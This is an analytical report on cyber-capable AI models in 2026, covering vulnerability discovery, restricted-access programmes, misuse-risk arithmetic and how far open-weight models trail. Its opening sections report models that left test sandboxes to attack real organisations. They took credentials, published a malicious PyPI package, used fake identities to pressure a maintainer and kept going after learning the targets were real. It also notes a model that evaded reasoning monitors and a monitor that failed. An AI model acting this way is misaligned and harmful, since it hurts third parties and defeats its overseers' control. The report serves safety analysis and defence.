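On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day and had then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, after a wider search, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

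All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the misuse classifiers that protect Anthropic's public releases.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
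- Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including the security company's scanner.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed the episode, the model usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
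- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January after it could not abort its task. Anthropic's first search missed this incident.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. If break-ins can go unnoticed this long, even by the developer that holds the records, a lack of reported incidents involving partners is weak evidence that none have happened.

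Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, where alignment means a model's tendency to do what people actually want. In September it revised that view, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to stop, because clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

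AISI had a similar incident during a test in late July. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

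Faults in the test explain part of this behaviour. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to think the task had no solution within the rules, and AISI had not told the models to stay off the open internet. But OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack, and some agents left those networks even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Later experiments made the faults look less important. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI also found that Mythos 5 continued after being told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test.

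OpenAI, Irregular and AISI are about as well vetted as users of these models can be, and none of them intended an attack. AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents in "privileged-access" settings as well as from people who misuse public models, and security partners work in such settings.

It is unknown how often this would happen in a partner's work. Anthropic's first review found 6 bad runs among 141,006, while AISI found 10 among 122. The tests were also unusual because the models worked on hard or impossible puzzles and were often told that everything was fictional. A partner's analyst would normally tell the model that the target is real. But Opus 4.7's mistake could easily recur in a penetration test, because a customer's network may connect to a supplier's servers that the customer has no right to let anyone test.

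Newer models are not reliably better at staying within authorised limits. OpenAI tested whether models stay on their authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol strayed in 48% of cases without its production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none. In September 2026, however, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software it relies on) more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models did. A partner therefore cannot assume that a model that scores well in one test will behave well in another kind of job.

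The behaviour also occurs outside security tests. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers of its unreleased models to run tests by default in a sealed environment with no internet access, check that it is sealed before every evaluation, and confirm that the task has a solution. The prompt should list permitted targets and actions, and state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A monitor should watch the run and end it if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

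These rules suit a partner that scans source code, because the model does not need the internet to read a repository. They are harder to follow in a test of live systems, where the model has to reach real machines and the partner can only restrict which machines it reaches. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing separate practices for organisations that use Mythos 5.

Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but developers relax those safeguards for partners. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are a less reliable substitute. One of Anthropic's would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also treated this as true. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when researchers told it to, according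 to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A network block works regardless of what the model writes.

### Which risks mediated access changes

The table compares mediated access with an arrangement in which every customer gets direct access to the same model.

| Route to harm | Effect of mediated access | Cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Smaller risk, because the customer can't direct the model | None in the reports by Anthropic, AISI and METR |
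| Insider or stolen credentials | Fewer logins to steal, but each may open more customers' files | Mythos Preview, as reported by Bloomberg; METR's key, for public models only |
| Theft of unfixed flaws | Larger risk, because one partner holds many customers' findings | None in those reports |
| Theft of the model | Almost no change, because the weights stay with the developer | None in those reports |
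| Model outside its scope | Little change, though specialists may set tighter limits | Hugging Face, the four Anthropic incidents and AISI's test |

A numerical example shows the trade-off between the second and third rows. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a break-in every year. If all of them have direct access, about ten intruders a year get a chance to use the model. If a single partner with the same 1% chance serves them all, an intruder gets that chance about once a century.

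But that one break-in could expose the findings of all 1,000 customers. This again averages ten exposed customers a year (1% of 1,000), and it adds to the existing risk because customers keep copies of their own findings and still suffer their own break-ins. A break-in at the partner would also expose customers all at once, so an attacker could strike many organisations before they had time to repair anything.

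A good security firm should be harder to break into than a typical hospital, but it is also a more attractive target, so the partner's 1% could be too high or too low. There is no public data on which effect is stronger. Faster repairs help either way, because a thief can use only flaws that haven't been fixed.

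## What defenders have gained, and which defenders

By June 2026, the members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Each flaw stays open to attackers until someone confirms it, writes a fix and gets users to install it. Measuring what defenders have gained therefore requires counting the possible flaws a model flags, those a person confirms, those the finder reports to the software's maintainers, those the maintainers fix, and the machines that receive the fix.

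### From suspected flaws to installed fixes

The most complete series comes from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, which are separate from the members' work. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results. The table compares its figures for 2 November with those for 22 May, which Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, except for the May number of candidates, which comes from Anthropic's 22 May progress report on Glasswing.

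| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | No count | No count |

Maintainers had fixed about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but reports still arrived much faster than fixes. Over the 164 days between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and recorded about 3 fixes a day. The number of reported flaws without a known fix roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace of fixing, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true pace is probably somewhat faster, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without a public advisory.

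Confirming candidates is slow too. Six outside security firms reproduce them, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and found 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. That percentage includes flaws already reported by others and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. The models therefore rarely report a flaw that doesn't exist, but the share of findings worth fixing must be lower than 94.2%.

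Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of the reports (3,225 of 5,087) straight to maintainers without this review. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. Maintainers therefore had to check most of the reported flaws themselves.

The models also tend to overrate how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked an earlier version of the record for VulnCheck, which sells information on vulnerabilities. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. In May, the outside firms had agreed with Mythos Preview's high or critical rating in 62.4% of the cases they reviewed. The 10,000 figure for Glasswing's members may be inflated in the same way, since Anthropic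 did not say who had rated those flaws.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, while the ledger behind it listed 202. The ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made him doubt Anthropic's accuracy rate. That doubt goes a little too far, because a finding also counts as withdrawn when editing its details creates a new entry, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). But his criticism of the bookkeeping had merit. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its own findings.

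The members' own results are harder to check. Aspen Digital notes that Anthropic did not release the raw data behind its May figures. Several members told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose large network carries other companies' web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic's report does not give the number Cloudflare had repaired.

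Outside data offers some support for the overall rise. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that 21 organisations entered about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The climb began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That timing is consistent with Glasswing contributing to the rise, but the count doesn't separate its share from that of OpenAI's programme or ordinary models.

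Mozilla's work on Firefox is the clearest case of a defender fixing the flaws it found, because Mozilla controls the code it searched. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users receive the fixes without doing anything. But GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 serious flaws in the browser.

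European agencies have tested the models on software that they depend on but mostly did not write. In November, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, published a joint report on their review of 27 software projects using several frontier models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI reports that the projects' maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed, or about 84. This is a good accuracy rate from users who don't sell the models, but it covers only the issues that maintainers had assessed and doesn't show how many they fixed.

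The curl project, whose data-transfer tool is built into much other software, got worse results. Of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported there, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to weigh against 88. But the ordinary bug shows a general problem with accuracy rates, because a maintainer can confirm that an issue is genuine without considering it a security flaw. OpenAI's summary of the European review does not distinguish ordinary bugs from security flaws.

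### Why confirming and fixing take so long

A model can search hundreds of projects at once, but only a handful of people may know a given project well enough to judge a report about it. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), said in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that each report takes hours or days to assess. Good reports take longer than bad ones, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. They rarely contain a fix, but the curl team can usually repair a flaw quickly once it has confirmed it.

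A year earlier, the complaint was about invented flaws. Stenberg stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026 because so many were worthless AI-generated text. By April, the quality had recovered and the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had risen above its 2024 level, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Stenberg expected this "avalanche" of good reports to make the overload worse, because many projects have no extra maintainers to handle them.

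OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August it was getting roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each takes four hours to assess, assessment alone rises from 36 hours a month, about one week of a person's time, to 280 hours, nearly two full-time jobs.

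Some of that work is wasted. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Delay also wastes work. Garrity found that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws by the time Anthropic reported them.

AI can also write patches, but this helps less than one might expect. OpenAI's Linux project produced a draft patch for every flaw, but only a small share of the repairs had reached the main kernel when the work ended. A maintainer still has to check that a patch removes the cause of the flaw and doesn't break anything else, and will be responsible for the new code for years. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. This average can't include flaws that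 are still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports to give them time to design repairs.

The Open Source Security Foundation's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that AI tools are now good enough at analysing flaws and planning repairs to speed up security work for short-staffed projects. That seems right for projects whose maintainers have time to learn the tools and check the results, but the tools are less help to a project run by one volunteer with only a few hours a week.

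Users then have to install the fix. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports from an ENISA study that 45% of the IT service providers surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems. The figure is discouraging because these firms look after other organisations' computers. Patching takes time because a patch can break a working system, so careful operators test it first, and a hospital or a power plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown. The Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026) argues that Europe should treat the rapid deployment of patches as critical infrastructure in its own right.

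### What partners can speed up

Security vendors that run a model for their customers are best placed to help with the customers' own code and systems. A vendor can reproduce a suspected flaw on a test machine, check whether an attacker could reach it, and draft and test a repair, which the customer can then approve without waiting for a volunteer. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it released its Claude Security scanner, whereas months of scanning open-source projects had by then led to 97 known fixes. It attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

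Partners can also protect a system before anyone patches it. They may write a firewall rule that blocks the attack, disconnect a machine that doesn't need to be online, or watch for attempts to use the exploit. In a managed service, the partner's staff may install the updates themselves, which could help a small customer more than finding another hundred flaws would.

Much of the work depends on people other than the partners. The partners can't decide which flaws a project fixes first or make it accept a patch. They usually can't shut down a customer's water pumps to install an update, and there may be no patch for a controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

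Partners can even add to maintainers' workload. If 20 vendors scan their customers' code with similar models, and all those customers use the same open-source library, each vendor may find the same flaw and report it separately. The vendors compete with one another and their findings are confidential, so they need a neutral place to compare notes before reporting. The US government's Gold Eagle programme, launched in July, is supposed to become a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In June, the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, a project to help maintainers deal with the reports, and Infosecurity Magazine counts at least four similar industry initiatives from the same summer.

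An efficient clearinghouse would remove duplicate reports, but it would not add people who can repair the code. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to secure open-source software only by finding and disclosing flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether projects can respond. A partner that profits from finding flaws in a library could help by sending a tested patch with each report, or by paying one of its engineers to work for the project.

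### What partner products have achieved

Almost all of these results come from people with direct access to a model. Mozilla, Cloudflare and the other Glasswing members ran Mythos Preview on their own code, and Anthropic scanned the open-source projects itself. ENISA also has direct access to OpenAI's models, through the Daybreak programme, and used them to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on. All four now have published fixes.

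CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, produced the result with the clearest effect on real attacks. It used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. But this required a team of specialists, which most customers of a partner product don't have.

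The figure of 2,100 patches from Claude Security is the closest thing to a measured outcome for mediated access, but it has three weaknesses. Anthropic runs the scanner itself, so no partner was involved. The scanner used Opus 4.7 at the time, which anyone could buy, so the figure can't show what customers gain from a restricted model such as Mythos. Anthropic also didn't report how many flaws the scanner found, how serious they were, or how many the customers would have patched anyway.

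The published evidence on partner products built on restricted models consists of vendors' statements. IBM says its service based on OpenAI's models can identify and validate exploitable flaws with read-only access to a customer's code, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*. Palo Alto Networks goes further by giving a measurement, a figure for exposures its service found that were missing from the CVE catalogue, but it did not compare the service with an ordinary assessment. SpecterOps praises GPT-5.6 Cyber in terms of its testers' speed and doesn't say whether their clients ended up safer.

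A fair comparison would randomly assign organisations of the same kind, such as water utilities, to three groups. The first would get a partner's product without the restricted model, the second would get the same product with the model, and the third would get direct access to the model, with training. Comparing the first two groups would show what the model adds. Comparing the second and third would show what customers lose, if anything, when the partner operates the model for them.

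The main measure should be how many serious flaws each utility has repaired on its working systems after 90 days. Counting only the flaws found would favour whichever group produced the longest lists. An independent firm should look for flaws at every utility before and after the trial, using the same methods throughout and without knowing which group each utility is in. It should also record the hours staff spent on false alarms and any service interruptions the repairs caused.

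Suppose 40% of utilities with the ordinary product repair most of their serious flaws in time, and 60% of those with the restricted model do. By a standard calculation, a trial with about 100 utilities in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI plans to expand its existing pilot for public bodies and water systems in stages. If it chose at random who joins first, those still waiting could serve as a comparison group, and nobody would lose a place.

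### Who gets access

OpenAI's restricted programme had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces and thousands of users in early September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. There may be fewer separate organisations, since one company can have several workspaces. Partners announced more than 35 products and services at the same time. Anthropic's Glasswing had about 50 members in April and invited about 150 more in June. Others have since been able to apply through its verification scheme.

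These numbers are small compared with the demand. Anthropic estimated demand at hundreds of thousands of users, and even if that means only 200,000, OpenAI's 2,000 approvals amount to 1%. Partner products could close much of this gap, because a single vendor may serve thousands of customers. But OpenAI's partner figure counts products, and the number of customers who use the restricted models through them would measure reach much better.

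Direct access also benefits people who never apply for it. Everyone who uses Firefox got Mozilla's 271 repairs. Most Glasswing members maintain code that huge numbers of people depend on, so giving access to a few organisations can protect many others, provided that those organisations fix what they find and the public installs the updates. This doesn't protect software that only one organisation uses, such as a utility's billing system, or the settings of that organisation's firewall.

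Open-source maintainers are eligible for access to the models but mostly encounter them through other people's reports. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford demanding compliance contracts, while the independent maintainers of the software those companies depend on are left "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools". This somewhat overstates the contract barrier, since individual maintainers can apply to both developers' lower tiers. But O’Shei is right about the imbalance, because a large vendor can assign a team to the results of a scan, while a maintainer with the same model has to deal with their own findings as well as the ones other people report.

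European maintainers also have new legal duties. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required organisations that act as stewards of open-source projects to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must also keep a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, although they are exempt from penalties, as TNW notes.

Small utilities rarely have the staff to qualify for direct access or to use it well. Mediated access makes the most sense for them, but they are also the least able to pay for it. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. Help Net Security reports that the teams reviewed their code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that the fixes worked without interrupting water service. OpenAI later held a meeting for utilities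 that drew participants from 40 states. Those utilities together serve more than half the US population, but their attendance does not mean that their control systems have been repaired.

Independent researchers are generally limited to the lower tiers of both programmes, so they usually can't use the models to carry out authorised attacks or develop exploits. A partner's product is no substitute, because it only returns results about the customer's own systems, while a researcher wants to follow a hunch through unfamiliar code. People working this way found some of the most important flaws in the past, so excluding them is a real loss, even if vetting them would be difficult.

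### Defenders outside the United States

Even ENISA, the public EU agency responsible for cybersecurity across 27 countries, had to wait for access. It obtained OpenAI's models in July 2026 after months of requests, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. Anthropic gave it Mythos 5 in September after negotiations with Brussels, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then, Glasswing's first members had been using a Mythos model for five months. Clubic adds that the agency still didn't have the newest version.

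OpenAI has also given access to the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses the models to protect civilian infrastructure, and NATO's communications agency has run up to 300 billion tokens through OpenAI's models in a month. That volume shows heavy use but doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed.

All of these bodies are in Europe or belong to a US-led alliance. Anthropic said that the organisations it invited to Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, but did not list the countries. OpenAI has promised to extend its subsidies to "partner countries". A hospital in Nigeria or Bolivia might still benefit through Firefox or Linux, or buy a product from a partner that operates there. Neither developer has published figures by country showing how often this happens.

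A country can also lose access it already has, as the US directive in June showed. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cyber agency ANSSI, told Clubic that month that France's certification scheme for cloud services can counter some risks, such as a supplier's "kill switch", but can't guarantee access to a technology if a government blocks its export. A partner based in Paris would have the same problem if its product ran on an American model.

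The EU's main alternative is to develop or adopt its own models. An action plan published by the Council of the EU says that companies outside the EU develop most frontier cyber capabilities, but that other models, including open ones, are already useful for defence. ENISA is testing how well models from the French company Mistral can find, fix and exploit flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). A ministry that needs to know its model will still work next year might sensibly choose one somewhat weaker than Mythos.

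### Commercial motives and what the subsidies have delivered

Some critics think the access programmes serve the companies that run them. OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict who can use the models, and that commercial services such as IBM's Project Lightwell then restrict the resulting fixes to subscribers or members. Users may therefore have to pay once for the search for flaws and again for the fixes, even though the programmes are supposed to make the public safer.

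In practice, the selection favours large firms. Partners need security staff, legal departments and the ability to carry considerable liability, and mostly established vendors and consultancies have these. Membership gives them a selling point that smaller competitors lack. The developers gain too, because each partner product creates steady demand for their models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* calls the new situation "a big opportunity" for OpenAI.

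A repair is just as useful when the motive is commercial, and the developers can fairly reply that a vendor with experienced staff is safer to trust with a dangerous model than a start-up with three employees. OpenAI also says it doesn't want defensive capabilities to be concentrated "in the hands of a few". Both companies point to the help they offer to those who can't pay. The table shows what each had promised and what it had reported at the time of its announcement or in the following weeks.

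| Support | What it offers | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: $1 billion for frontline defenders (September 2026) | Credits for its models, with training and technical help | None at launch; fixes at some water utilities under the earlier $1 million offer |
| OpenAI: pilot with MS-ISAC (September 2026) | Access, guided training and hands-on help for US public bodies and water systems | None at launch; number of participants not given |
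| OpenAI: Patch the Planet (June 2026) | Security engineers who check findings and help open-source projects fix them | No count of fixes at launch |
| Anthropic: Defender Advantage Fund (August 2026) | $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security | None at launch; recipients not yet named |

The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, meant for water systems, the electric grid, local government, small banks, nonprofits and open-source projects, beginning in the United States. OpenAI wants the recipients to use all of it within six months. A utility could review a lot of old code in that time. But new flaws will keep appearing after the credits run out, and a utility that has built its security work around OpenAI's models will then have to pay for them or start again with something else. The offer costs OpenAI less than its face value, because OpenAI sets the price of the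 product it is giving away.

The pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) teaches participants how to validate findings, decide which matter most and coordinate repairs, which is the work that now holds defenders back. MS-ISAC already shares warnings with thousands of US public bodies, including schools, public hospitals and utilities, and helps them respond to incidents. For a utility with one overworked technician, the pilot's training is probably worth more than the credits. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI will expand the pilot once it has a repeatable approach.

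Patch the Planet also provides engineers from Trail of Bits, who check the models' findings before a maintainer has to look at them. If they do this well, they take over the part of the job that occupies Stenberg's team for hours or days. The bug bounty company HackerOne is also involved. When OpenAI launched the project, it said that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone". By that standard, the project should publish how many fixes maintainers have accepted, as Anthropic does.

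Anthropic's $35 million fund will pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in a way other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. The last aim is the most ambitious, since a project could avoid hundreds of future vulnerability reports by rewriting its riskiest code in a language that prevents memory errors. The fund started with a few large pilot grants, and Anthropic promised to name the first recipients within weeks.

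TNW objects that "credits are not maintainers", because a project needs people to use the credits. In cash, $35 million would pay for 175 years of an experienced engineer's work at $200,000 a year, but access to Claude doesn't give a maintainer an income. Anthropic has also given some money, including $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. More of the help should probably be money, because Anthropic's own dashboard shows that Claude had produced far more findings than people had been able to review, and that maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

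## Weighing the defensive benefit against the misuse risk

Nobody has published how often approved users misuse cyber-capable models, or how often customers get harmful output from a partner's product. A simple calculation can still show which of these rates matters more and how low it would have to be. The probabilities, repair rates and customer numbers below are illustrative.

### Counting diversions

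Suppose a developer gives n organisations direct access, and each has a probability q of a diversion in a given year. A diversion means that an employee, or a thief with a stolen login, uses the organisation's access to attack somebody else's systems. The expected number of diversions a year is n × q. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n, because (1 − q)^n is the chance that none of the n organisations has one.

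Suppose q, the chance that a given organisation's access is diverted in a year, is 0.5%. With 2,000 organisations, roughly the number OpenAI had approved by September, the developer should expect 10 diversions a year and is almost certain to have at least one. With 35 partners instead, the expected number falls to 0.175 a year, or about one every six years, and the chance of at least one in a given year is 16%.

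The estimate so far leaves out the partners' customers. Suppose the partners serve 1,000 customers each, 35,000 in all, and each customer has a yearly probability e of extracting something harmful, such as enough detail to attack another company. Mediated access then leads to 0.175 + 35,000e incidents a year, which is more than the 10 from direct access if e is above about 0.028%, or one customer in 3,600.

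The threshold is so low partly because the partners serve 17.5 times as many organisations. If all 35,000 customers had direct access at the same q, the developer should expect 175 diversions a year, and mediated access would be safer unless e reached about 0.5%. The right comparison depends on what access the customers would otherwise have. Most small hospitals and utilities would have none, so the stricter threshold applies to them. But in their case the developer should also count the flaws they repair with the partner's help, which may justify some extra incidents.

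### How the assumptions change the result

The calculation treats all incidents as equally harmful, which they are not. Someone with an analyst's login usually gets more out of the model than a customer does, and may also be able to open many customers' files. The table shows the break-even value of e when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption (all illustrative) | Break-even e |
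|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.028% |
| Each partner is ten times as likely to suffer a diversion | 0.024% |
| A diversion at a partner does 20 times as much harm | 0.019% |
| The developer stops half of the diversions under direct access, but no incidents under mediated access | 0.014% |
| An extraction by a customer does a tenth as much harm | 0.28% |
| All 35,000 customers would otherwise have direct access | 0.5% |

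The misuse risk depends only slightly on the partners' own reliability, because there are so few partners, but heavily on how much harm a customer can do with the product's outputs. A developer that approves products should therefore put most of its effort into testing those outputs. Partner reliability would matter more if a diversion at a partner did much more harm than one at an ordinary organisation. At 57 times the harm, mediated access would be no safer even if no customer ever extracted anything.

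Diversions and extractions are also unlikely to be independent, so they would tend to come in clusters, although their expected number stays the same. All customers of a product face the same filter, so a trick that works for one may work for all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody publishes such a trick, and that 3% of customers then use it. The average is 10.5 extractions a year, close to the break-even point, but on average 99 years out of 100 would have none and the other would have 1,050. A developer that notices quickly and switches the product off could prevent most of them.

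To be 95% confident from experience alone that e is below the break-even level of 0.028%, a developer would need about 10,700 customer-years without an extraction, and would have to be sure of noticing any that occurred. Testing is faster. The probability e is the share of customers who try to extract something multiplied by the share of those who succeed. Skilled testers with ordinary customer accounts could measure the success rate, but nobody can measure in advance how many customers will try. If one customer in 1,000 tries, mediated access breaks even at a 28% success rate.

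The calculation leaves out accidents in which a model attacks the wrong target while an honest user is running it. The number of these accidents depends on how many jobs the model does and how well each one is confined, and much less on who holds the account.

### How much defenders can repair in time

Restricted access can also give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. If defenders fix a share k of the known, unfixed flaws each month, and a comparable model becomes openly available after L months, a share (1 − k)^L of the flaws will remain by then and defenders will have fixed the other 1 − (1 − k)^L.

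| Share fixed each month (illustrative) | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | 17% | 19% | 31% |
| 10% | 34% | 47% | 52% | 72% |
| 19% | 57% | 72% | 77% | 92% |

Raising the repair rate from 10% to 19% has the same effect as doubling the time available. A developer can't control when its competitors catch up, but it can help raise the repair rate, for example by paying engineers to check findings and write fixes. Judging from Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers have fixed the open-source flaws the company reported to them at close to the rate in the 3% row. Companies that repair their own code are probably faster.

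The formula is optimistic in several ways. It assumes that defenders know all the flaws at the start. If the model finds them at an even pace over six months, defenders who fix 10% a month will have fixed only about a quarter of them by the end, not 47%. Repairs may also slow down once the easy ones are done. And an attacker's model may find flaws that the defenders' model missed.

A flaw should count as fixed only when users have installed the patch, because even Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, could turn published patches into exploits.

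The time available also depends on when a defender gets the model. If the lag is seven months, an agency that waits five months for access has two months left. At 10% a month, it can fix 19% of its known flaws in that time, while a defender with access from the start can fix 52%. This is a good reason to widen access to trusted defenders early.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer has no more control over private copies than over stolen ones. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, attackers can get the same capability without an approved account.

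*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, provides the best measurement of the lag. It compares each open-weight model's release date with those of closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer practice attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

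AISI considers its result on the longer attacks weaker, because it has fewer of these tests and a model may get stuck for reasons unrelated to its security skills. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

At first, that jump looked hard to repeat. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but did not reach the highest level of exploitation, which is running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best US models reached that level on 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step practice attack, in one of ten attempts.

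Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in the middle of August and released its weights about two weeks later, just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On the same set of Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, competes with Z.ai and favours restricting such models, but there is some support from elsewhere. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

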